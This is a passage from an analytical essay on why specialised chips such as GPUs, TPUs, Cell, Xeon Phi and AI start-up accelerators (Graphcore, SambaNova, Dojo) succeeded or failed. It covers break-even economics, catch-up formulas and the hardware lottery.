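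Researchers also shaped their networks to suit the hardware. The memory on a GTX 580 limited AlexNet's size and was the reason it was split into two halves. Ideas that ran badly on GPUs were harder to test. The researcher Sara Hooker later called this selection effect the "hardware lottery". GPUs therefore suit modern AI partly because they had already succeeded, and that part of the fit can't explain their success.

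AMD's experience is evidence that luck doesn't fully explain Nvidia's success. AMD sold graphics cards to the same gamers as Nvidia, including the fast 2009 card that Larrabee would have had to compete with. If a gaming market and a suitable chip had been enough, AMD should have gained about as much from neural networks as Nvidia did. The clearest difference is that Nvidia had spent years developing CUDA while it brought in little money, and AlexNet's code was written in CUDA.

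Timing mattered for the TPU too, but Google could see the demand before it started the project. Engineers had been building chips for neural networks since around 1990, including the MA-16, which was also a systolic design. In 1995 researchers began using 25 workstations, each with a custom chip called T0, that ran speech-recognition networks 25 times as fast as an ordinary workstation of the time. These chips had much the same technical advantage as the TPU, but the networks of the 1990s were not useful enough to create a market for them.

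## General explanations, 2018 to 2021: when a specialised chip pays

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers offered three explanations of why specialised chips had begun to replace ordinary processors for some work. The computer architects John Hennessy and David Patterson attributed this to slowing progress in ordinary processors. Neil Thompson of MIT and Svenja Spanuth of RWTH Aachen University calculated how fast a specialised chip must be, and how many its maker must sell, for it to pay. Sara Hooker, a researcher at Google, argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware. All of them wrote after GPUs had succeeded with neural networks, so Itanium, Cell and Xeon Phi are a harder test of these explanations.

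### Slower progress in ordinary processors

Hennessy and Patterson gave their account in their Turing Award lecture in June 2018 and published it in 2019. Ordinary processors became about 50% faster each year from 1986 to around 2002, but by 2018 they were gaining only a few percent a year. One cause was heat. Smaller transistors used to need proportionally less power, so engineers could pack more into the same area without making the chip hotter. That stopped being true between about 2007 and 2012.

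The other cause was that out-of-order execution, which had beaten Itanium, was also reaching its limits. A processor that starts four instructions per cycle and takes 15 cycles to finish each one can have 60 in progress, about 15 of them branches. To waste less than 10% of its work, it must predict each branch correctly 99.3% of the time. In tests, an Intel Core i7 discarded an average of 19% of the instructions it started.

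Hennessy and Patterson concluded that large gains would have to come from chips built for one domain, such as graphics or neural networks. Such a chip can apply one instruction to many numbers, let software manage its memory, and calculate with fewer bits. Programmers can also use a language made for the domain, such as TensorFlow, which shows the compiler where the parallel work is.

Cell had the first three advantages and went on sale in 2006, when ordinary processors were already improving more slowly. Xeon Phi arrived in 2012, well into that slowdown. Their makers dropped both, while GPUs from the same years survived, so the slowdown cannot explain which designs succeeded. The fourth advantage separates the cases better. Cell's programmers moved data by hand, and Xeon Phi's users mostly brought existing scientific code, but by 2017 neural-network researchers were writing in frameworks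 that hid the hardware. That was not true in 2006, when CUDA was only an extended form of C. Itanium was a general-purpose chip, but Hennessy and Patterson thought its approach suited only narrow domains with simple branches.

Patterson co-wrote Google's 2017 TPU paper and Hennessy chaired its parent company, but they did not predict that the TPU would win. In 2019 they wrote that it was hard to say which of the many new designs would, if any.

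### How long a lead lasts

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, treat specialisation as a race. A specialised chip starts ahead, and ordinary chips catch up because they improve every year. Suppose the specialised chip is k times as fast at launch and ordinary chips improve by a fraction r each year. After t years the ordinary chips are (1 + r)^t times as fast as they were, so they draw level when this equals k:

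t = ln(k) / ln(1 + r)

Thompson and Spanuth use US government price statistics to estimate r, the annual improvement in performance per dollar, at 48% from 2000 to 2004, 29% from 2004 to 2008 and 8% from 2008 to 2013. At those rates, a tenfold lead lasts about 6, 9 and 30 years respectively.

Both rates are uncertain. The chart behind them is labelled as yearly price declines, and if the price of a given amount of performance fell by 48% a year, performance per dollar nearly doubled each year. A tenfold lead would then have lasted only three and a half years. The 8% may be too low, and Thompson and Spanuth note that economists dispute the price data. On a standard benchmark, processors still improved by 22% a year after 2005, and at that rate a tenfold lead would last about 12 years.

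The size of a specialised chip's lead is just as hard to determine. Nvidia's own list of programs that suit GPUs showed speedups of 5 to more than 35 times over ordinary processors. Intel researchers compared older chips, carefully tuned the ordinary processor's code, and found an average advantage of about 2.5 times. If ordinary processors improve by 29% a year, they take 14 years to close a 35-fold lead and less than four to close a 2.5-fold lead.

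### Break-even sales

The maker of a specialised chip also has to recover the cost of designing it. Thompson and Spanuth assume that either kind of chip costs $50 to make and that an ordinary chip has another $50 in fixed costs. Designing a specialised chip costs $30 million, which its maker spreads over all the copies sold. They then compare buying one specialised chip with spending the same total on a series of ever-faster ordinary chips, each used for four years.

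Suppose a chip is ten times as fast and sells 167,000 copies. Each copy carries $180 of design cost, so it costs $230, or 2.3 times as much as an ordinary chip. The same money would pay for ordinary chips for 9.2 years. If those chips improve by 48% a year, their average speed over the period is ten times their starting speed, so the two purchases do the same amount of work. In general, the break-even point satisfies:

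T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (c × N))

k = ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + r))

Here m is how long buyers keep an ordinary chip (four years), F the design cost, c the production cost ($50), N the number of specialised chips sold, and T the length of the comparison in years. The table gives the catch-up time and break-even volume for each case. The volumes at 29% come from applying the same equations to Thompson and Spanuth's middle rate.

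| Speed advantage at launch | Ordinary chips improve 48% a year | 29% a year | 8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.8 years; 1,000,000 chips | 2.7 years; 410,000 chips | 9 years; 81,000 chips |
| 10 times | 5.9 years; 167,000 chips | 9 years; 98,000 chips | 30 years; 27,000 chips |
| 100 times | 12 years; 83,000 chips | 18 years; 51,000 chips | 60 years; 15,000 chips |

The low volumes in the last column rest on an unrealistic assumption. At 27,000 copies, each specialised chip costs about $1,160, nearly 12 times as much as an ordinary one, so the equations assume that the buyer uses it for 46 years. Specialised chips are mostly used for work that splits into parallel pieces, and a buyer with such work could instead spend the money on 11 ordinary chips and have more computing power from the first day.

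If both kinds of chip last four years, a specialised chip that is k times as fast as an ordinary one pays when it costs less than k ordinary ones. With the same costs, a tenfold lead then needs about 32,000 sales and a twofold lead 200,000, however fast ordinary chips improve. Slower progress still helps the specialised chip, because ordinary chips improve while it is being designed. If a chip is designed to be ten times as fast as those on sale when work begins, and takes three years to reach the market, its lead shrinks to 3.1 times if ordinary chips improve by 48% a year, but only to 7.9 times if they improve by 8%. The break-even volumes are then about 116,000 and 40,000. The slowdown therefore cuts the break-even volume by a factor of about three, compared with six in Thompson and Spanuth's version. These sums leave out electricity and servers, which usually favour the specialised chip.

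Rewriting software adds to the fixed cost of a specialised chip. At Thompson and Spanuth's estimate of $11 per line, rewriting a program of 100,000 lines costs about $1 million, which is small beside the other $30 million of fixed cost. Rewriting the 45 million lines of Microsoft Office would cost about $500 million and raise the break-even volume nearly 18-fold. At the same rate, Google's neural-network programs of 100 to 1,500 lines would have cost at most $16,500 each to rewrite for the TPU. The cost of rewriting also makes it harder for users to leave a specialised chip, which helped Nvidia once researchers had written their programs in CUDA.

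### The five chips

Itanium clearly fails this test. HP's 1993 simulations predicted about a twofold lead over conventional processors. With conventional processors improving 48% a year, that lead would last less than two years, but Itanium reached the market seven years after the partners announced it. Moving the software would also have cost other companies a great deal.

Whether specialisation paid off for Cell depends on the market. Sony's console sales far exceeded every volume in the table, but Roadrunner used only about 12,000 chips of the scientific version, fewer than the table's smallest volume. Thompson and Spanuth blame the end of the Cell line partly on the difficulty of programming the chip.

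Cell also shows that 8% a year understates how fast ordinary chips improve on parallel work. Speed per chip rose by at least 34% a year between the Opteron in the early Cell tests and the one in the machine that replaced Roadrunner, mostly because AMD kept adding cores. At that rate, ordinary chips would close a tenfold gap in about eight years.

Xeon Phi's speed advantage over ordinary Xeons was too small. Recompiled programs ran at most about twice as fast, and at that speedup the table gives a break-even volume of 81,000 chips, or 200,000 if chips last four years. The Cori supercomputer, a large customer, used 9,300.

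GPU makers had almost no design cost to recover from scientists or AI researchers, because sales to gamers had already covered it. Google's TPU passes Thompson and Spanuth's test because they assume a tenfold speedup for it and judge that Google's own use was a large enough market. Their explanation therefore fits all five chips, as long as Cell counts as two products.

Thompson and Spanuth also made a broader forecast, which they repeated in the 2021 journal version. They predicted that as users move to specialised chips, ordinary processors will lose the sales that pay for their improvement, so they will improve even more slowly and more users will leave. But AI chip companies have since become major customers for the newest manufacturing processes, which makers of ordinary processors use too. Nvidia's H100, for example, uses a 4-nanometre process. Thompson and Spanuth had expected specialised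 chips to stay mostly on older processes, and many of the people they interviewed doubted that shrinking transistors past 7 nanometres would pay.

### Rivals can specialise too

The calculations so far compare a specialised chip with an ordinary processor, but the TPU's main competitor was the GPU, another specialised chip. When the TPU launched in 2015, its peak speed was 33 times that of Nvidia's K80. If GPUs had improved by 8% a year, that lead would have lasted 45 years. But in 2016 Nvidia released the P40, whose peak speed was half the TPU's.

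Nvidia could catch up so quickly because it had not yet designed a GPU for neural networks. Ian Buck, the head of its accelerated computing business, said in The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* that the company had designed the K80's architecture for traditional scientific computing in 2009, when nobody had tried deep learning on GPUs. Buck may be strictly right about deep learning, but he had co-authored a 2005 paper on running machine-learning programs on GPUs.

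Nvidia then copied what had worked. Its P4 and P40 did 8-bit arithmetic, as the TPU did, and Nvidia says the P4, a small card for inference, reached 21.8 trillion 8-bit operations per second. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small matrices. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* points out that Thompson and Spanuth had not explored this option of combining general and specialised circuits on one chip. Part of the gain came from moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which a company can do only once.

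The catch-up formula still works if r is the rival's rate of improvement. The performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled about every two and a half years, which is growth of 32% a year. At that rate, a tenfold lead lasts about eight years, and a twofold lead lasts two and a half, about as long as it takes to design a chip. A newcomer that sets out to build a chip with twice the performance per dollar of today's best GPU will therefore only match the GPUs on sale when its chip is ready.

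The formula also assumes that the specialised chip never improves. If its maker releases better versions, and they improve by a fraction s each year, the lead lasts:

t = ln(k) / (ln(1 + r) − ln(1 + s))

When s is at least as large as r, the rival never catches up. Cell's s fell to zero when IBM stopped developing it, while Google kept releasing new TPUs.

### When the workload changes

Thompson and Spanuth mention that a chip design soon becomes obsolete if the calculations it was built for keep changing, but they leave this out of their equations. AI is a good place to look for this effect. Yazdanbakhsh (2025), in *Beyond Moore's Law*, estimates that a chip takes two to three years to develop, while machine-learning methods often change within weeks or months.

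The mix of neural networks Google runs can change a lot in that time. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017. According to *TPU v4* (2023), a paper by Google's engineers, Transformers made up over 20% of the work on the third TPU generation in 2019. Large language models made up over 30% of the work on the fourth generation in 2022, two years after OpenAI published GPT-3. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) puts Transformers at 74% of the company's neural-network work in 2026. Recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, fell from 29% in 2016 to under 0.5%. A chip that Google had tuned for LSTMs in 2016 would have lost nearly all its work.

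Yet the basic design survived. The same paper reports that the block diagram of the second TPU, from 2017, still describes every training TPU up to Ironwood, introduced in 2025. The engineers built the chip around two large cores for matrix arithmetic, and LSTMs and Transformers both consist mostly of matrix multiplication. They also chose a number format that gives up precision for a wider range, which suits neural networks in general. This is Google's account of its own chips, but the mix of networks shifted by a factor of seven or more, which is a real test of a design. Yazdanbakhsh, who also works at Google, is less confident and warns that new attention methods or longer texts could soon make Transformer hardware outdated.

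### The hardware lottery

The hardware itself may have helped to keep the workload stable. Hooker (2020) uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available software and hardware, whether or not it is the better idea. Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had convolutional networks by 1982, and by 1989 they had combined them with backpropagation, the standard way of training a network by tracing its errors backwards. The field took about three decades to accept them, largely because ordinary processors were too slow at the matrix arithmetic. In 2012 a Google project used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

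Hooker's example of an idea poorly suited to the available hardware is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs. This made the design harder for researchers to try, but it doesn't show that capsule networks would have succeeded on other hardware. Hooker acknowledges that such counterfactuals are hard to test.

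The hardware lottery explains the success of neural networks better than that of particular chips. Cell reached 98% of its peak on dense matrix multiplication, so it should have suited neural networks too, but IBM had stopped developing it three years before AlexNet. Xeon Phi went on sale shortly after AlexNet won, when the winning code was already written in CUDA. Software and timing mattered as much as the fit with the arithmetic. The fit between Google's TPU and neural networks was hardly luck, because its designers chose the workload first. The lottery affected Itanium through software, because programs already existed for x86 and a rival needed a very large advantage to replace it.

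Hooker also reports that a chip makes economic sense only if it will be used for more than three years. Designers therefore choose safe targets, such as matrix multiplication, and this makes unusual ideas more expensive to try.

### Missing attempts

All these tests use five famous chips, and nobody has a full list of attempts to build new architectures. Two of the five lasted, but 40% is not an estimate of the success rate, because many smaller projects left little trace. Itanium, Cell and Xeon Phi are well known because large companies spent heavily on them and sold them for years. Hooker lists several machines from the 1980s and 1990s that few people now remember, including the Connection Machine, a parallel computer whose maker went bankrupt, and an analogue neural-network chip from 1991. Thompson and Spanuth mention ClearSpeed, which made highly parallel chips and had to shrink after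 three years because of low sales. If there were 20 attempts in all and only these two succeeded, the success rate would be 10%, and with 100 attempts it would be 2%.

The list also leaves out some successes, because people rarely notice a specialised circuit that works well inside another product. Thompson and Spanuth estimated that by 2018 general-purpose processors covered less than 20% of the area of an iPhone's main chip, and specialised circuits for graphics, motion sensing and neural networks took up most of the rest. Adding these circuits would make specialisation look much safer than it does from the five famous cases alone.

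The gaps also make it hard to identify causes. Cell was hard to program and failed, but GPUs were also hard to program before CUDA. Thompson and Spanuth note that only the most determined programmers used GPUs for anything but graphics at that time. Without information about the forgotten projects, there is no way to tell how often difficult programming ended a chip line and how often the maker fixed the problem.

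Even a complete list would need a rule for what counts as an attempt, because a product can fail while the idea behind it succeeds. The ILLIAC IV, a 1970s supercomputer in which 64 processors carried out the same instruction together, had no commercial successor, but GPUs use the same principle. IBM demonstrated out-of-order execution in 1967 on a machine of which it sold only about 15, and the technique became standard in PCs after the Pentium Pro in 1995.

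## AI chip companies, 2014 to 2025: why most did not displace the GPU

The neural-network chips of the 1990s came too early to find a market. AlexNet's win in 2012 helped create one, and investors began to fund chips meant to beat GPUs at neural networks. Peddie, in *Jon Peddie Research releases its Q1’26 AI Processors Quarterly Update series report*, puts the money committed to AI chip start-ups since 2000 at over $28.8 billion. Nervana, Wave Computing, Graphcore and SambaNova were among the best-known recipients, and Tesla funded a similar project, Dojo, itself. None of the five took a significant share of AI computing from Nvidia, although SambaNova and Dojo got a second start in 2026.

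### Nervana and Habana

Naveen Rao and two colleagues founded Nervana in San Diego in 2014. The company raised about $25 million, and Intel bought it in August 2016 for a reported $350 million or more.

Nervana's main technical bet was a number format called Flexpoint. Each floating-point number normally carries its own exponent, so a chip has to align two numbers before adding them. Flexpoint stored a whole block of numbers as 16-bit integers with one shared exponent, which let the arithmetic units be integer circuits that need less space and power. However, a large number in a block makes the small ones less precise. If the largest value is 1,000, the numbers can only change in steps of about 0.03, so a value of 0.01 rounds to zero. Software had to monitor the values for this problem during training and adjust the exponents.

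In October 2017 Intel promised to ship the first Nervana chip by the end of the year. In May 2018 it reported that the chip multiplied matrices at about 38 trillion operations per second, over 96% of its peak. But Nvidia's V100, already on sale, had a 16-bit peak about three times as high. Intel kept the chip for software developers and postponed commercial sales to a successor, which it presented in November 2019. The successor replaced Flexpoint, the first chip's number format, with the one Google used in its TPUs.

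A month after that presentation, Intel bought the Israeli company Habana Labs for about $2 billion, and early in 2020 it stopped work on Nervana's training chip. Results from MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for AI hardware, may show one reason. In its first inference round, in November 2019, two Nervana inference chips together classified about 10,600 images per second, while one Habana chip classified about 14,500. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Intel had designed the Nervana chips to use much less power.

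Habana's training chips, called Gaudi, were more conventional. *LLM-Inference-Bench* (2024) describes the second generation as having two large matrix engines, 24 programmable cores and 96 gigabytes of HBM. The programmable cores are VLIW processors, the type of design that HP's research for Itanium started from. Customers could buy Gaudi, unlike Nervana's chips, but in October 2024 Intel said Gaudi would miss its $500 million sales target for the year. Intel planned to follow Gaudi with a GPU.

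### Wave Computing and dataflow

A GPU usually runs a neural network one operation at a time. Each operation reads its inputs from HBM and writes its results back for the next operation to read. A dataflow chip runs several operations on different parts of the chip and passes results directly from one part to the next.

Suppose three operations in a row each transform a one-gigabyte block of data. If they run separately, they read three gigabytes from memory and write three back. A dataflow chip reads one gigabyte at the start and writes one at the end. It does the same arithmetic but moves a third as many bytes, so by the roofline formula a program limited by memory bandwidth can run up to three times as fast.

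The compiler has to divide the chip well, though. If the three operations contain 60%, 20% and 20% of the arithmetic and each gets a third of the chip, the largest one takes 1.8 times as long as it would with a proportional share. The other two wait for it, and the chip reaches only 56% of its peak. A GPU avoids this problem because every operation gets the whole chip. GPU and TPU compilers also began fusing neighbouring operations, which captures part of the benefit.

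Wave Computing, a Californian company that started around 2010, built a dataflow chip with 16,384 small processors and no central clock. It raised over $200 million and planned to sell complete machines for training neural networks. Wave presented the design at a conference in 2017 with estimated speeds, but no MLPerf results for the chip appeared. The company bought the processor business MIPS in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy in April 2020. It emerged from bankruptcy a year later under the name MIPS, with a business in conventional processor designs and without an AI training machine.

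### Graphcore's on-chip memory

Nigel Toon and Simon Knowles planned Graphcore in 2012 and set up the company in Bristol in 2016. Its chip, the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU), went on sale in November 2019. *Dissecting the Graphcore IPU Architecture via Microbenchmarking* (Jia, Tillman and colleagues, 2019) reports detailed measurements of the chip, made for the trading firm Citadel on a test system that Graphcore supplied.

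The IPU had 1,216 cores, each with 256 kilobytes of SRAM, and no other memory apart from registers. Each of Cell's eight SPEs had the same amount, but Graphcore's compiler arranged the data transfers that Cell's programmers had to write by hand. The designers expected the whole neural network to stay on the chip. The cores could also run different programs, so branches that split a GPU's warps did not slow the IPU.

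The IPU's cores could together read their memories at 45 trillion bytes per second. The chip's peak speed was 124.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a program had to do about 2.8 operations per byte read to keep it fully busy, compared with 156 on Nvidia's A100. Language-model inference for a single user does only about one operation per byte at 16 bits. By the roofline formula, memory bandwidth therefore limits it to at most 36% of peak speed on the IPU and 0.6% on the A100.

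Jia and colleagues found the IPU clearly faster than Nvidia's V100 at matrix multiplication with 32-bit numbers, but found no clear winner with 16-bit numbers. They judged that the IPU's 304 mebibytes of on-chip memory was typically enough for many models then in use.

The table compares that memory with the size of three OpenAI models, at two bytes per parameter. The later Graphcore chip is the Bow IPU, which has about 900 megabytes, and the A100 is the 40-gigabyte version from 2020.

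| Model | Parameters | Memory for the parameters | First IPU, chips needed | Later IPU, chips needed | A100, chips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 117 million | 0.23 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 350 GB | 1,098 | 389 | 9 |

The models grew 1,500-fold in two years, while the memory on Graphcore's chip grew about threefold. Training needs much more memory than storing the parameters alone, because it usually also keeps a gradient, two running averages and a more precise copy of each parameter, for a total of about 16 bytes per parameter. Holding all of this for GPT-3 takes roughly 3,100 of the later IPUs or 70 A100s.

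Splitting a model over many chips also brings back the slow transfers that on-chip memory was supposed to remove. Jia and colleagues measured 108 billion bytes per second between the two IPUs on a board, about 400 times less than the chip's own memory could supply. Little data has to cross between chips if each one holds several whole layers. But each of GPT-3's 96 layers has about 1.8 billion parameters and would have filled a dozen of the first IPUs, so the chips would have had to exchange data within every layer.

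Graphcore responded by adding ordinary memory outside the chip. *A Comprehensive Performance Study of Large Language Models on Novel AI Accelerators* (Emani, Foreman and colleagues, 2023) reports that Graphcore supported GPT-3 on 256 of its later chips. Together, those chips hold about 230 gigabytes of SRAM, too little for the model's parameters at 16 bits, so part of the model had to be stored in the 32 gigabytes of slower memory attached to each chip. Relying on external memory made the IPU similar to a GPU, but with much less fast memory beside the chip.

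### Graphcore's sales and sale

Investors put about $700 million into Graphcore and valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. Microsoft had signed a contract for its chips in 2019 (Techzine, *After Arm adventure, SoftBank acquires British AI firm Graphcore*). But SiliconANGLE (2024) reports that Graphcore had sales of $2.7 million and a pre-tax loss of $205 million in 2022. At the H100's release price, $2.7 million would buy about 80 of them. Graphcore cut its staff by a fifth to 494 people and closed its operations in Norway, Japan and South Korea (insideHPC, *SoftBank Acquires AI Chip Company Graphcore*, 2024).

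SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an undisclosed price. Bloomberg's sources put it at around $600 million, while AnandTech's *Troubled AI Processor Developer Graphcore Finds a Buyer* (2024) cites reports of $400 million and $500 million. All three figures are less than investors had put into the company.

Graphcore blamed the wider economy for weak demand, according to Alliance News' *Bristol-based AI chipmaker Graphcore bought by SoftBank*. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, because Nvidia's data-centre sales rose by about 40% in roughly the same year.

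Graphcore's engineering team survived. SoftBank has since put $457 million into the company and set it to work on a chip called Izanagi for SoftBank's data centres, according to Peddie's *Graphcore’s IPU doing well at SoftBank*. In May 2026 Graphcore opened an engineering campus in Bengaluru (Gandhi 2026, *Graphcore's Bengaluru Campus opens its doors*).

### SambaNova

Rodrigo Liang, a former processor designer at Sun and Oracle, founded SambaNova in 2017 with two Stanford professors. In 2021 the company announced a $676 million funding round, which took its total funding to over $1 billion and its valuation above $5 billion. It called itself the world's best-funded AI start-up.

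Like Wave, SambaNova built dataflow chips. Its compiler takes a network written in PyTorch and lays the operations out over the chip's arithmetic and memory units. Unlike Graphcore, it did not rely on SRAM alone. Its SN40L chip has 520 mebibytes of SRAM, 64 gibibytes of HBM and up to 1.5 tebibytes of ordinary memory. The ordinary memory is the slowest of the three, but on a single chip it could hold all of GPT-3's parameters. Emani and colleagues report that four of SambaNova's earlier SN30 chips could train a model with 176 billion parameters, while Intel had validated GPT-3 on 384 Gaudi2 cards. These are the configurations the companies supported. They don't indicate speed, but they show that a dataflow chip need not run out of memory.

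The evidence on speed is thinner. The SN40L peaks at 638 trillion 16-bit operations per second, about two-thirds of an H100. *LLM-Inference-Bench* mentions speedups of 2 to 13 times from fusing operations, but the baseline was SambaNova's own hardware without fusion, not a GPU. SambaNova claimed 461 tokens per second for one user on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, according to digidai's *The $5 Billion Valuation That Couldn't Last*. A single H100 could produce at most 48 with 8-bit parameters. But SambaNova used 16 chips, and operators can also combine GPUs.

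By late 2025 SambaNova was looking for a buyer. *英特尔背书，AI芯片新秀SambaNova估值或达百亿，四个月内暴涨五倍* (董) relays a report by The Information that Intel discussed a price of about $1.6 billion, less than a third of SambaNova's 2021 valuation. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, was also SambaNova's chairman. The talks had stalled by January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *SambaNova Said to Seek Funding After Intel Takeover Talks Stall* (2026). In February SambaNova raised $350 million, partly from Intel, and agreed to sell inference systems with Intel (CRN, *Intel Inks ‘Multiyear’ AI Inference Deal With SambaNova After Acquisition Talks End*).

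Five months later, SambaNova raised $1 billion at an $11 billion valuation. That was roughly five times its valuation a few months earlier, according to *SambaNova raises fresh funding at an $11bn valuation* (Dina, 2026).

### Tesla's Dojo

Tesla uses large amounts of video to train the networks that steer its cars, and in 2021 it unveiled the D1, a chip designed for that job. According to ServerNews' *Tesla сообщила о планах по выпуску ИИ-ускорителей SI и Dojo 3* (2026), Tesla joined 25 of these chips into one tile with 11 gigabytes of SRAM, which works out to about 440 megabytes per chip. TechInsights' *Tesla Dojo Opens for AI Training* describes the D1 as having extraordinary bandwidth to neighbouring chips but no connection of its own to external memory. Tesla wanted many chips to behave as one flat grid of processors.

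Holding GPT-3's parameters would take 32 Dojo tiles, or 800 chips. Tesla's driving networks may have been much smaller, but about a week after the unveiling, SemiAnalysis' *The Tesla Dojo Chip Is Impressive* argued that neither the single processor nor the whole system had enough memory.

In July 2023 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would spend over $1 billion on Dojo by the end of 2024. SemiAnalysis' *Tesla AI Capacity Expansion* attributes Tesla's small stock of AI hardware, about 4,000 V100s and 16,000 A100s, partly to repeated delays of Dojo's D1 chip. Tesla then began to buy far more Nvidia hardware. It published no MLPerf results for Dojo, so outsiders can't tell how the D1 compared with Nvidia's GPUs.

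Elon Musk disbanded Tesla's Dojo supercomputer team in August 2025. He wrote that it made no sense to develop two very different chips when Tesla's next car chips would also be fairly good at training (Transport Topics). He called the planned second generation of Dojo "an evolutionary dead end" (BusinessGhana, *Elon Musk confirms shutdown of Tesla Dojo an evolutionary dead end*). The Decoder reported that most of Tesla's computing power would now come from Nvidia and AMD (*Tesla has shut down its Dojo supercomputer project*).

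In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would restart work on a third generation of Dojo (Gülen 2026, *Tesla restarts Dojo3 supercomputer project as AI5 chip stabilizes*). But *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) shows that the new chip abandons the original approach and instead uses several smaller pieces of silicon with stacked HBM, much like a current GPU. Tesla has given no speed, memory size or date for it.

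### Separating the causes

The growth of language models explains Graphcore's trouble best. It can't explain Nervana's or Wave's, because Intel dropped Nervana's chip and Wave went bankrupt before OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. It also doesn't explain the trouble at SambaNova, which had plenty of memory. The change was not a complete surprise even for Graphcore, because OpenAI released the full GPT-2 XL in November 2019, the month the IPU went on sale, and that model already needed ten IPUs.

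Software is a more general explanation, but it is harder to measure. All the systems that Emani and colleagues tested could run PyTorch, so customers did not have to rewrite their networks from scratch, as Cell's programmers did. The Argonne researchers still chose GPT-2 XL, then four years old, partly because they could get it running on every system in reasonable time. Reaching full speed takes further work. An unnamed former SambaNova customer, quoted by digidai, said engineers spent weeks learning the dataflow approach and reorganising their models. That comment is weak evidence, but immature software also held back AMD's MI300X. heise online's *AI chip start-ups* (2026) cites experts who think many of these companies underestimate the effort that competitive software takes.

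Buyers also had few benchmarks with which to compare AI chips. Gwennap, in *Where's the AI Competition?*, written as Nvidia was introducing the H100's generation, found that SambaNova, Groq and Cerebras had published few or none. Among the best-funded start-ups, only Graphcore had official MLPerf results, and its chips were well behind the A100's generation in speed and power efficiency. Emani and colleagues believed their 2023 study was the first to compare language models across such a range of AI chips. As late as January 2026, *DABench-LLM* proposed a standard benchmark for dataflow chips. The lack of benchmarks was probably more a symptom of the start-ups' difficulties than a cause, since a company with good results has every reason to publish them. Gwennap suspected that the companies hadn't published results because their hardware was weak and their software unoptimised.

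Nvidia's progress hurt every newcomer. Graphcore's peak 16-bit speed rose 2.8-fold from its first chip to the Bow, which reached 350 trillion operations per second in 2022. Nvidia's rose about eightfold from the V100 of 2017 to the H100, also announced in 2022. By the catch-up formula, Nvidia's growth of roughly 50% a year would erase a twofold lead in 20 months. Graphcore's first chip only matched the V100's 16-bit peak, and within months of the Graphcore chip's release, Nvidia's A100 had two and a half times its peak speed. Nervana's first chip was already behind Nvidia's chips when Intel described its speed.

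Access to memory and manufacturing has mattered mainly in the last couple of years. SambaNova's chips need HBM, and the report by 董 cites tight supply as a possible limit on the company's growth. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Cut AI Chip Memory Specs for Optimus* (2026) reports that Tesla reduced the memory on its AI5 and AI6 chips so that it could make more of them, and that Musk expected a negligible loss of performance. But Graphcore's and Tesla's early chips used no HBM, so a shortage of it can't explain their failure, and their designs would have been well placed for one.

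A large, reliable customer helped Google's TPU through its early generations, and most of these companies lacked one. Microsoft's contract did not give Graphcore steady sales. Peddie thinks SoftBank's ownership now guarantees the company a buyer, since SoftBank can put Izanagi in its own data centres without a competition. But Tesla's Dojo had a guaranteed buyer from the start. Tesla designed the chip, owned the workload and controlled the software, as Google did with the TPU, and still decided that buying GPUs was better. On Google's own programs, the TPU was 15 times as fast as the GPU it replaced, and nothing Tesla published suggests a lead of that size for Dojo. A guaranteed buyer can support a good chip while its software improves, but has no reason to keep paying for one that is no better than the alternative.

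### The founders' reply: the market came later

The people who built these chips say instead that customers did not yet need them. When SambaNova raised its $1 billion in July 2026, Liang said the valuation reflected "the central role that fast inference now plays" in business AI (SambaNova, 2026). CFi.CN's *AI芯片新贵SambaNova融资10亿 估值飙至110亿美元* (2026) quotes him as saying that the market is showing "hockey stick" growth as customers look for cheaper ways to produce each token.

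SambaNova's turn to inference has a sound technical basis. In 2021 few people used language models, and the most important work was training, which suits GPUs much better than generating text does. SambaNova now proposes using Nvidia's GPUs to process the prompt and its own chips to generate the answer, which Liang says makes generation five to ten times faster. Groq and Cerebras also turned to inference, using the kind of large on-chip memory that Graphcore had built its chips around.

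The reply is weaker for the companies that failed earlier. Wave and Dojo built machines for training, so a boom in inference would not have helped them much. Graphcore had the memory bandwidth for fast inference. But a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits would have needed 78 of its later chips, compared with one H100, so Graphcore could have sold such a system only to customers willing to pay a lot for speed.

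SambaNova's recovery is also weaker evidence of demand than its valuation suggests, because several of its large customers are its investors. Vista Equity Partners, which co-led the February round, plans a cloud company that Liang says brings $3.5 billion in revenue commitments. Intel is a shareholder and a customer. SoftBank's Vision Fund led the 2021 round, and SambaNova (2026) named SoftBank Corp. as the first customer for its SN50 chip. JPMorganChase, which chose SambaNova's chips for its own computing in July, is a more independent buyer. SambaNova's actual revenue isn't public. The Information estimates that Nvidia's share of the inference market has risen in recent years to 74%.

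### How many companies are there?

Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, has published the closest thing to a census of AI chip companies. At the end of March 2026, it counted 135 companies that made or planned to make AI processors, of which 99 were start-ups and 36 were publicly held. It forecasts that only about 25 specialised companies will survive to 2030. The firm sells its reports for $2,500 each, and its published summary does not explain how it made the forecast.

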